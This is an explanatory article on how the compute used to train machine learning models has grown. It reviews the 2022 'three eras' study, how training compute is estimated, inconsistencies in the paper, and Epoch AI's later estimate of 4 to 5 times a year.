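# Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning: how fast the computation used to train AI has grown

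## What the 2022 study measured and how

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. During training, a program feeds examples to the model and adjusts its parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Large models have billions of parameters and learn from trillions of words, so training one can take a total such as 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

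In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected estimates of the compute used to train 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They also saw a possible separate trend of very large models from late 2015. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes the dataset and has kept adding to it.

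Researchers usually name compute, data and algorithms as the three inputs to AI progress. Compute is the easiest to measure, since a better algorithm has no natural unit. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that more training compute predictably improves language models. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.054 when developers use the compute efficiently. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by about 12 percent.

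Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms let a later model match an earlier one with fewer operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim and Sevilla co-wrote, adds that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. It also argues that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers do more after the main phase of training. Training compute is only one input to AI, so its growth rate does not translate directly into a rate of improvement.

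### The 2018 starting point

The paper built on *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that researchers usually cite as *AI and Compute*. The analysis covered 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind. Compute per system rose 300,000-fold, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. That increase is a little over 18 doublings, which would take about five years at that pace, consistent with the span from 2012 to 2017.

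In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues added ten older papers to the analysis, going back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. Training compute in these papers doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly matching Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. The older papers often omitted details of the computers used, and for these OpenAI aimed only to estimate compute to within about a factor of ten.

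Amodei and Hernandez based their widely quoted trend on only fifteen data points. They chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the sample favoured heavy users of compute. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled since the 2018 analysis. A larger sample was needed to test whether the fast trend was real and whether it had continued.

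### Two ways to estimate training compute

Few papers report how much compute training took, so outside analysts have to work it out. Sevilla and colleagues adopted the two methods that Amodei and Hernandez had used.

One method counts operations from the model's design and its data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. This is the forward pass, and it produces a prediction. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It costs about twice as much, because each layer of the network needs two calculations of the forward pass's size: one for its own weights, and one for the error signal that goes back to the layer before it. Two operations plus four makes six per parameter per token:

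training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The model's developers made the same calculation in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), using 174.6 billion parameters, and got 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. They left out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounts for less than 10 percent of the total.

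The shortcut remains accurate for much bigger models. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6 percent. The formula needs adjusting for some designs and training methods. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, apply the same parameters at many points of an image, so the analyst counts connections instead. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, takes more computation per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) keeps the factor of six for ordinary training but uses at least eight for this stage, since the model must first generate the answers.

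The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak largely because they have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. AlexNet's developers reported training it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of about 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Amodei and Hernandez used 5.5 days and an assumed utilisation of 33 percent, and estimated the training compute at 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP when they counted operations instead.

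Utilisation is the weakest part of these estimates because papers seldom report it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the guide behind the 2022 estimates, recommends assuming 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other networks. But Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, says the researchers often assumed 10 percent and often had to guess the chip from the year of publication. Assuming 30 percent instead of 10 triples an estimate. The number format also matters, since chips run faster at lower numerical precision. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a later set of rules, discusses MedBERT, a model that trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers did not report the precision, which alone could change the result fourfold.

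When developers disclose enough to apply both methods, the results are close. Epoch AI found that they differed by at most a factor of 1.7 for a few such models, and Erben and colleagues found an average difference of a factor of 1.4 across 23. The methods may agree less closely for systems whose chip and utilisation the analyst had to guess. Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it can. The European Commission (2025) has since adopted both formulas in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, with an error margin of 30 percent. Developers with their own usage logs can reasonably hope to meet that margin, but outsiders often cannot, especially for recent models whose developers disclose almost nothing.

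Estimating training compute requires deciding which operations count as training. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. They count both because the moves depended on the model's current state and were used directly in its next update. Leaving out the games would cut the total by a factor of more than 500. This would affect the well-known 300,000-fold rise in training compute, which has AlphaGo Zero as its end point.

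### From 123 systems to a growth rate

Sevilla and colleagues included only what they call milestone models, because estimating compute for every machine learning system since 1950 was not feasible. Each system had to have an explicit learning component, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion for importance: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on earlier results, or deployment in a notable context. The authors used their own judgement for papers from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to be cited.

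The study then excluded systems trained with unusually little compute for their time. It compared the logarithm of each system's compute with those of systems published within about a year and a half of it. A system's Z-score is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean of that group. The study excluded any system more than 2 standard deviations below the mean. For example, if systems of a certain date average 10²⁰ FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the cut-off is 10¹⁷ FLOP. Most of the excluded systems came from fairly new areas such as poker, the card game Hanabi, and simulated hide and seek.

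The filter relies partly on judgment, because the authors first picked the outliers by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their choice. Their description is also inconsistent. The main account of the method gives five exclusions and a window of 1.5 years, while a figure caption gives seven exclusions and a table of terms gives a window of 2 years. With about a hundred systems left, two more or fewer should hardly matter. However, the filter removes only low outliers, and most of those are recent, which makes the line through the remaining points steeper. The authors kept high outliers because they wanted to study the models at the leading edge, and they used a second Z-score threshold to mark some of those as large-scale.

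The growth rate comes from a log-linear fit, a straight line through the logarithm of compute plotted against publication date. Steady exponential growth looks like a straight line on such a plot. On an ordinary scale, the few largest models would dominate the fit, and everything before about 2015 would be indistinguishable from zero. The slope is in orders of magnitude per year, so a slope of 0.6 means compute multiplies by 10^0.6, or about 4, each year.

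The authors used a bootstrap to estimate how much chance could have affected the slope. A computer drew a new sample of systems from the dataset, with repeats allowed, and fitted the line again. It did this 1,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the uncertainty range. In each round, it also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to account for errors in the estimates. The factor of two matches the differences the authors had seen between their two methods.

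Random errors of this kind tend to cancel out, but systematic errors do not, and the bootstrap cannot detect them. If every estimate were too low by a factor of three, the trend line would be lower but have the same slope. An error that grew or shrank over the years would change the slope, but only slightly. For example, if real utilisation rose 2.5-fold over a decade while the analysts assumed a constant value, they would miss about 0.04 orders of magnitude a year, compared with a slope of 0.6 or more. The line for 2010 to 2022 rises from about 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP, so twofold or threefold errors in individual estimates matter little, and the choice of systems matters more.

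Some researchers state the growth rate of training compute as a doubling time and others as an annual growth factor. A quantity that doubles every T months doubles 12/T times in a year, so its annual growth factor is 2^(12/T).

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.5x | 8x | Sevilla and colleagues, before 2010 |
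| 9.9 months | 2.3x | 67x | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models from late 2015 |
| 6 months | 4x | about 1,000x | Sevilla and colleagues, after 2010 |
| 5.2 months | 5x | about 3,000x | upper end of Epoch AI's later estimate |
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 205,000x | OpenAI, 2012 to 2018 |

A small change in doubling time affects annual growth much more when the doubling time is already short. Cutting it from 20 months to 19.2 barely changes annual growth, while cutting it from 6 months to 5.2 raises annual growth from fourfold to fivefold. Either the longer period or the separate treatment of the largest models is enough to explain the difference between doubling times of 6 and 3.4 months, which compounds to a factor of about 200 after five years.

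### The limits the authors admit

Sevilla and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from their data and list its weaknesses. The criteria for a milestone are partly subjective and favour large, recent models. They argue that this makes the estimated doubling times too long, if anything, because the largest models seem to grow more slowly than the rest. This argument holds if the bias towards large models is equally strong in every period. If it is stronger after 2020, when judgement replaced citation counts, the latest points are too high and the true doubling time is longer than the estimate.

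The dataset also leans towards published work in English. The authors think the bias towards English hardly matters, since most scientific research appears in English. They worry more about secrecy, because some companies publish little about their commercial systems, and even published papers often leave out the training time.

The fit for 1952 to 2009 rests on only 19 systems, about one for every three years, and the 95 percent range for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months. The authors expect that a much larger sample would include more obscure papers with smaller budgets. If these were spread evenly over time, the fitted line would move down without changing its slope. But obscure papers from the 1970s are harder to find than recent ones, so the early doubling time would probably be slightly longer. The authors published the reasoning behind each estimate alongside the data, so readers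 could check the arithmetic, and few people had suggested corrections.

The dataset deliberately covers only the final training run, the one that produced the published model. Its largest omission is the computation used in earlier runs. Developers usually train many versions first to test ideas and choose settings, and some runs fail. Epoch AI includes pre-training, the long first phase on general data, but leaves out these trial runs, mainly because papers seldom report them. Erben and colleagues also argue for excluding them on principle, because discarded experiments contribute more to the field's general knowledge than to any one model.

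*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives figures for how much this leaves out. It compares three companies' spending on compute for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs took 9.6 percent of about $5 billion. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

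Training compute in the 2022 sense is therefore a poor measure of what it takes to develop a model. Counting only the final run distorts the growth rate less. If final runs always took the same share of total compute, both would grow at the same pace. If the share had fallen from a half to a tenth over ten years, total compute would have grown about 0.07 orders of magnitude a year faster than final runs did, which is small compared with a slope of 0.6. The figures from Denain and Wu cover only 2024 and 2025, so we can't tell from them whether the share has changed.

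## The three eras and how firm each one is

Sevilla and colleagues divide the history of training compute into a Pre Deep Learning Era, a Deep Learning Era and a Large-Scale Era. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the dominant approach in the early 2010s. The third era overlaps with the second. From late 2015 onward, the authors fit separate trend lines to a group of very large models and to all the others, which they call regular-scale models.

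| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The paper gives inconsistent values for some of these results. The first era's doubling time is roughly 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the table of main results and 18 in the conclusion. All three lie within the 95 percent range, but compute would have grown about 60 times more by 2010 at 18 months than at 21.3. The fitted line rises from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 58 years, which is about 33 doublings and agrees with 21.3 months.

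The range for regular-scale models is also doubtful. For the same period and nearly the same systems, the authors elsewhere report a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a much narrower range of 5.1 to 6.2. The wide range appears next to a fitted line that ends at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but doubling every 5.7 months for twelve years would take the line above 10²². That end point and the wide range both resemble those of a separate fit to the systems of 2010 to 2016, so the narrower range is probably the right one for the whole period.

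The gap between large-scale and regular-scale models is given as 10 to 100-fold in the paper's abstract and 100 to 1,000-fold in its conclusion. Both can be right at different dates, because the gap narrows over time. In the paper's fits for 2016 to 2022, the large-scale line starts about 1,300 times above the regular-scale line and ends about 30 times above it. If both trends continued, the lines would meet around 2027, and "large-scale" models would then be no larger than the rest. The two growth rates therefore can't both last, however one interprets the third era.

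In their online summary, Sevilla and colleagues also write that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, but the fitted line for all models rises by a factor of about 60 million. The larger figure presumably comes from comparing some of the smallest early systems with the largest recent ones.

### The break around 2010

The change of pace around 2010 is the firmest result. The ranges before and after it are far apart, and errors in the early estimates could not explain the difference. If compute had doubled every 6 months from 1952 to 2010, it would have grown 10³⁵-fold instead of 10¹⁰-fold. The older papers that OpenAI added in 2019 show a similar contrast.

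The early pace is close to Moore's law, which people often take to mean that computers double in speed every two years. On that reading, faster hardware accounts for nearly all the growth before 2010. Doubling every 21.3 months instead of every 24 adds only about a thirteenfold increase over 58 years, so researchers had to increase the number of chips or the length of training very little. From 2010 to 2022, Moore's law would have given a 64-fold increase, but training compute grew about a million times more than that.

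OpenAI's researchers thought the slower early trend probably came from limits on how much compute people could use and how much they would spend. They also noticed that the booms and busts in AI funding hardly show in the early data. This fits the comparison with Moore's law, because growth that came mostly from better computers would have continued even when interest in AI was low.

The start of the deep learning era is harder to date, because compute did not jump in any one year; only the slope of the trend changed. Sevilla and colleagues tried two starting dates. Using 2010 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months for all models (5.0 to 6.2, 98 systems), and using 2012 gives 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7, 91 systems). The doubling time for the earlier era also changes little, from 21.3 months if the era ends in 2009 to 19.6 if it ends in 2011. The growth rates therefore depend little on the date chosen,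 but the compute data are not enough to determine which date is right.

The authors chose 2010 on historical grounds. Many accounts start the era with AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in September 2012. AlexNet was large, ran on graphics chips (GPUs) and clearly beat older methods, but the authors found earlier systems with some or all of these features:

- **Size and depth.** Networks at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues built a network for reading handwritten digits with up to nine hidden layers, one more than the authors count in AlexNet.
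- **Graphics chips.** Researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs by 2006. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues used them for a network with 100 million parameters.
- **Performance.** Cireşan's networks made large gains on handwritten digits and beat traditional methods at recognising traffic signs. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues surpassed all competitors on a language task based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

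Speech recognition also changed before AlexNet. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues ran a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009. By early 2012, four leading research groups agreed that deep learning would bring major advances.

These examples show that deep learning did not begin with AlexNet. They are weaker evidence for Sevilla and colleagues' claim that training large models on GPUs was already common in 2010. OpenAI described GPU use in machine learning as uncommon before 2012, and a few pioneering papers are consistent with that. Sevilla and colleagues call the start date open to reasonable debate, and their summary places it between 2010 and 2012. A gradual change over those years fits the evidence better than either date.

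### The separate trend of large models

The third era is much less secure. In their summary, Sevilla and colleagues call the division into three eras "one of the more speculative contributions" of the paper. They picked the large-scale models by eye, as they had the low outliers. The earliest is the first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, from late 2015. They chose a Z-score threshold to match this selection, 0.76 standard deviations above the mean.

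This threshold is low. In a single bell-shaped distribution, about 22 percent of models would be at least that far above the mean, and 19 of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022, or 24 percent, exceed the threshold. Some models in almost any period would count as "large-scale" under the same rule, so it can't by itself show that a new kind of model appeared in 2015.

In a revised version of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues tested two lower thresholds on the models of 2016 to 2022.

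| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Regular-scale models | Their doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 63 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.6 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 57 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 51 | 6.7 months (4.9 to 9.9) |

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* notes that the doubling times change little with the threshold. However, the ranges for the two groups overlap at every threshold, so even the difference in growth is uncertain. The number of models near the border also casts some doubt on whether large-scale models are a separate category, since one would expect a gap there if they were. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 adds 12 models, about twice as many as a single bell-shaped group would have in that band. The paper lists 13 systems that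 could reasonably go on either side, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and several large language models.

Two versions of AlphaGo from 2017 strongly influence the trend. In the dataset, AlphaGo Master took about 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero took about twice as much as AlphaGo Master. No system passed AlphaGo Zero until August 2021. These two high points make later growth look slower because they fall near the start of the trend line.

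Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning shows this effect in a separate analysis of record-setting models, those that took more compute than every model before them. Between 2009 and 2016 the record doubled every 7.2 months (3.1 to 11.9, seven models). With the two AlphaGo systems included, the doubling time after 2016 is 8.5 months in the results table but "one-year" in the text. Without them it is 7.5 months. That fit has nine models instead of seven, because some smaller systems then become record-setters, and it accounts for 93 percent of the variation in log compute, up from 66 percent with AlphaGo included. The upper limit given for the 7.5-month estimate, 7.1 months, must be a misprint, since it is below the estimate itself. The paper's range for the slope implies roughly 6 to 12 months.

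Without the two AlphaGo systems, the record grew about as fast after 2016 as before, but it jumped between the two periods. The trend line for the earlier record-setters ends near 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the line for the later ones starts near 10²¹, about 300 times higher. This is better evidence for a one-time rise in the size of the largest training runs than for slower growth afterwards. The evidence comes from only 16 models, though, and the authors caution against fitting trends to record-setters because outliers tend to dominate those trends.

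The results by domain are another reason for caution. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision (5.1 to 7.4, 25 systems), every 4.8 months in language (4.1 to 6.2, 36 systems), and every 6.8 months in the remaining fields combined. The estimate for games is 4.5 months, with a 95 percent range of −4.1 to 35.5. A negative doubling time means that compute shrank, so the 13 game systems show no clear trend. These systems include AlphaGo and its successors. A trend line that starts with Go programs and ends with language models partly reflects the change of field.

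Sevilla and colleagues think the break is real because companies suddenly spent much more on some flagship projects. They cite outside estimates of about $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. They suggest that publicity may have justified the cost of the game systems, while OpenAI could earn money from GPT-3. These rough estimates support the idea that some projects were unusually expensive, but they fall over time, which would be unexpected if companies had moved to a new and steadily rising level of spending. Sevilla and colleagues also ask whether AlphaGo was simply a unique project, and say they cannot tell without inside knowledge.

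The jump may also have had a technical cause, which could well have coincided with larger budgets. OpenAI explained in 2018 that, until about 2016, using more chips at once brought diminishing returns. New methods, such as much larger batches of data and automated searches that train thousands of candidate networks, then made it practical to spread training across many more chips. Specialised chips and faster connections also helped.

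"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also takes the steady growth of regular-scale models as a sign that the large models followed a separate trend. Compute for regular-scale models doubled every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards. This argument is weak because the threshold for counting a model as large rises with the average. Removing the top quarter of models relative to their contemporaries should therefore leave the slope much the same even if there is only one trend. With the large models included, the doubling time after 2016 is 6.7 months (4.9 to 10.0), which is also compatible with no change in pace.

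As for the apparently slower growth of large-scale models, Sevilla and colleagues say that it might be noise. If it is real, they suggest four possible causes:

- A worldwide chip shortage from 2020 to 2022 raised prices. In 2021 graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price.
- Developers had to split the largest models across many chips, which takes specialised engineering teams and can be extremely difficult.
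- Budgets that had already reached millions of dollars were harder to keep multiplying. By one estimate, Google's T5 language-model project cost $10 million in total, and T5 was far from the largest.
- Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them.

The shortage came too late to explain slow growth before 2020. Engineering and cost could have mattered throughout. If secrecy increased over the period, unpublished models would make the measured growth too low. But none of these explanations is needed if the slower trend comes mainly from two exceptional Go programs near its start. In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 threshold with a simpler definition based on the ten largest models, partly because that definition is less sensitive to outliers.

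### Why OpenAI found faster growth

To explain why Amodei and Hernandez had found a doubling time of only 3.4 months, Sevilla and colleagues fitted their own data to the same period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, in December 2017. The period after that, and the two together, gave these doubling times in months:

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale, from September 2015 |
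|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

With 31 systems instead of 15, the estimated doubling time for 2012 to 2017 is 3.7 months, very close to Amodei and Hernandez's 3.4. Their estimate was therefore reasonable for those years despite the small sample, but it was a poor guide to the decade as a whole.

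The authors offer two readings. In the first, a single trend slowed after 2017. In the second, a separate trend of large models began in late 2015, and Amodei and Hernandez combined it with the older one. Their line would then look steep because it began with ordinary systems and ended with exceptionally large ones. The authors prefer the second reading. Without the large-scale models, the doubling time is nearly the same before December 2017 (4.5 months) and after it (4.2 months).

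In these fits, compute across all models doubled every 3.7 months in the first part and every 4.5 months in the second, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. Both parts can be faster than the whole because the line drops between them. The first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. A slowdown alone would not cause this drop. The large systems of 2016 and 2017 probably pulled up the end of the first line, much as the second reading suggests. For regular-scale models, the drop is only about fivefold.

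Alex Lyzhov's claim that growth had stalled is a further test. He estimated in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which he estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

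This comparison depends on a few uncertain estimates. Lyzhov first put AlphaStar at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. One reader of his post cited an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov replied that this calculation had probably counted all 600 of AlphaStar's agents as training for the full 14 days, although DeepMind had added them one after another. Another reader pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards that hold several chips, and that the right figure was 6 × 10²². The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest. The more careful calculations put AlphaStar below AlphaGo Zero, and Lyzhov's conclusion about the largest runs still holds.

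However, only the compute record stalled. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, compute for milestone models in general doubled every 4.5 months between December 2017 and February 2022. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* counts Lyzhov's result as evidence against a single trend, since the 3.4-month doubling did not continue. Lyzhov's result rules out that trend, but it doesn't establish a second one. A single trend with a doubling time of about six months, plus two Go programs far above it, would also produce a stall in the record, because other developers would need several years to catch up with AlphaGo Zero. This explanation needs fewer assumptions than a separate Large-Scale Era, and it fits the record-setting models once the two AlphaGo systems are left out.

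Later models also make a lasting stall unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in May 2020. That is a doubling every 5.6 months. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It was the first model to use more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, a level Lyzhov had said the old trend would reach by 2021.

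## The later estimate of 4 to 5 times a year and whether it still holds

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the 2022 analysis with 333 compute estimates instead of 98, covering notable models (its later name for milestone models) released since 2010. It found that their training compute had grown 4.1x a year. The 2022 data had given 4.4x, with a 95 percent range of 3.8 to 5.3, so the new figure fell within that range and the old trend had held. Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of recent growth, equivalent to doubling every 5.2 to 6 months.

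### Several trends in one figure

The range of 4 to 5 is a rounded summary of separate fits to different groups of models, not a confidence interval. The fits all end in May 2024.

| Models | Start of period | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable, since the 2022 paper | February 2022 | 4.4x | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Frontier (ten largest at release) | 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9 to 5.7 |
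| Frontier, without two AlphaGo systems | about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1 to 7.3 |

Language models grew so fast at first because they started small. Around 2020, about when GPT-3 appeared, the largest language models caught up with the largest models of any kind, and growth slowed to about 5.0x a year. This estimate is less certain than the others. A fit that allows a sudden jump in 2020 gives 6.7x a year, and Epoch AI accepts that the evidence is consistent with growth of up to 7x.

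Training compute for the largest models at individual companies grew at similar rates: 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta. The ranges overlap, so these figures do not show that Meta's true rate was higher. OpenAI's main GPT models alone give 10.9x a year, but that estimate is based on only five models and has a range of 4x to 63x.

The agreement between these fits is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups share many models. GPT-4, for example, is a notable model, a frontier model, a language model and an OpenAI model, so an error in the estimate of its training compute would affect all four fits.

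### From large-scale models to the ten largest

The 2022 paper defined large-scale models by how far their training compute exceeded the average of their time. Under that rule, adding many small models to the database lowers the average, so more models count as large. Epoch AI's new rule avoids this problem by counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest on its release date. The choice of ten hardly matters, because growth since 2010 is between 5.15x and 5.44x a year with any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty.

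The change of definition removed most of the evidence for a slower third era. In the 2022 paper, the training compute of large-scale models grew 2.3x a year. The old definition gives 3.7x (3.4 to 4.0) on the 2024 data, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first covers 2016 to 2022 and the second 2010 to 2024. The new definition gives 5.3x for the same data and period as the 3.7x, so the difference between those two rates is due to the definition alone. Over 14 years, it compounds to a factor of more than 100.

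The new definition also reverses the 2022 finding that training compute grew more slowly for the largest models than for the rest. Under the new definition, it grew faster for the largest models than for notable models in general from 2010, and at nearly the same rate after 2018.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which used Epoch AI's database, still took 1 October 2015 as the start of the large-scale era when it selected models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* now uses "large-scale" for any model above 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that does not depend on a separate trend.

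### A slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI found that growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018, rather than that a separate era had begun. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had already reported a slowdown after about 2017. The *Summary of Scaling AI* from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, describes steep growth for most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s. Lohn analysed Epoch AI's data, so his result is not independent evidence. He also included only models within 10 percent of the previous record, which makes his result more sensitive to outliers than a top-ten rule would.

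To test for a slowdown, Epoch AI compared four descriptions of the frontier data: a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a line that changes slope once, a line that may also jump when its slope changes, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. Adding parameters to a description never worsens its best fit, so Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and analysts usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence.

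| Description | BIC with AlphaGo | Recent growth | BIC without AlphaGo | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 239 | 5.3x | 222 | 5.3x |
| Change of slope | 201 | 3.3x | 202 | 4.2x |
| Jump and change of slope | 195 | 4.4x | 203 | 4.8x |
| Ever steeper curve | 276 | – | 262 | – |

"AlphaGo" here means AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because most of their compute went into simulating games. With or without them, both descriptions with a break in 2018 score far better than a straight line. The size of the slowdown is much less certain. According to the main text, including AlphaGo lowers recent growth to 3.3x a year, but the best-scoring description in that case, the one with a jump, gives 4.4x. The best-scoring description without AlphaGo gives 4.2x, so including it makes little difference to the recent rate when the best-scoring descriptions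 are compared.

A second test, cross-validation, gives less support for a slowdown. It measures how well a line fitted to part of the data predicts the rest. Without AlphaGo, the mean squared error is 0.53 for a straight line and 0.51 for a line that changes slope, so the change in slope barely improves the predictions. Epoch AI rejected a similar change in slope for Google DeepMind's models because cross-validation did not support it. By the same standard, the frontier slowdown is plausible but not established.

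Epoch AI suggests that researchers before 2018 were using much less compute than was available, and could scale up quickly on small groups of chips. Training runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

### From GPT-3 to the end of 2026

Epoch AI also checked whether growth of 4 to 5 times a year, starting from GPT-3, matches the training compute of later models. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and GPT-4 appeared 2.8 years later. At 4x a year, compute would grow about 49-fold in that time, to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 5x a year, it would grow about 91-fold, to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is between the two.

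The same calculation can start from GPT-4 and continue to xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and to December 2026.

| Starting point | Date reached | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | March 2023 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) |
| GPT-3 | December 2023 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) |
| GPT-4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
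| GPT-4 | December 2026 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | no known model |

The first two rows are not a real forecast, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data that produced the growth rates. Epoch AI therefore also calculated the rates from data before GPT-3's release, and got 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates would have predicted between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a range that includes the true value but spans a factor of nine.

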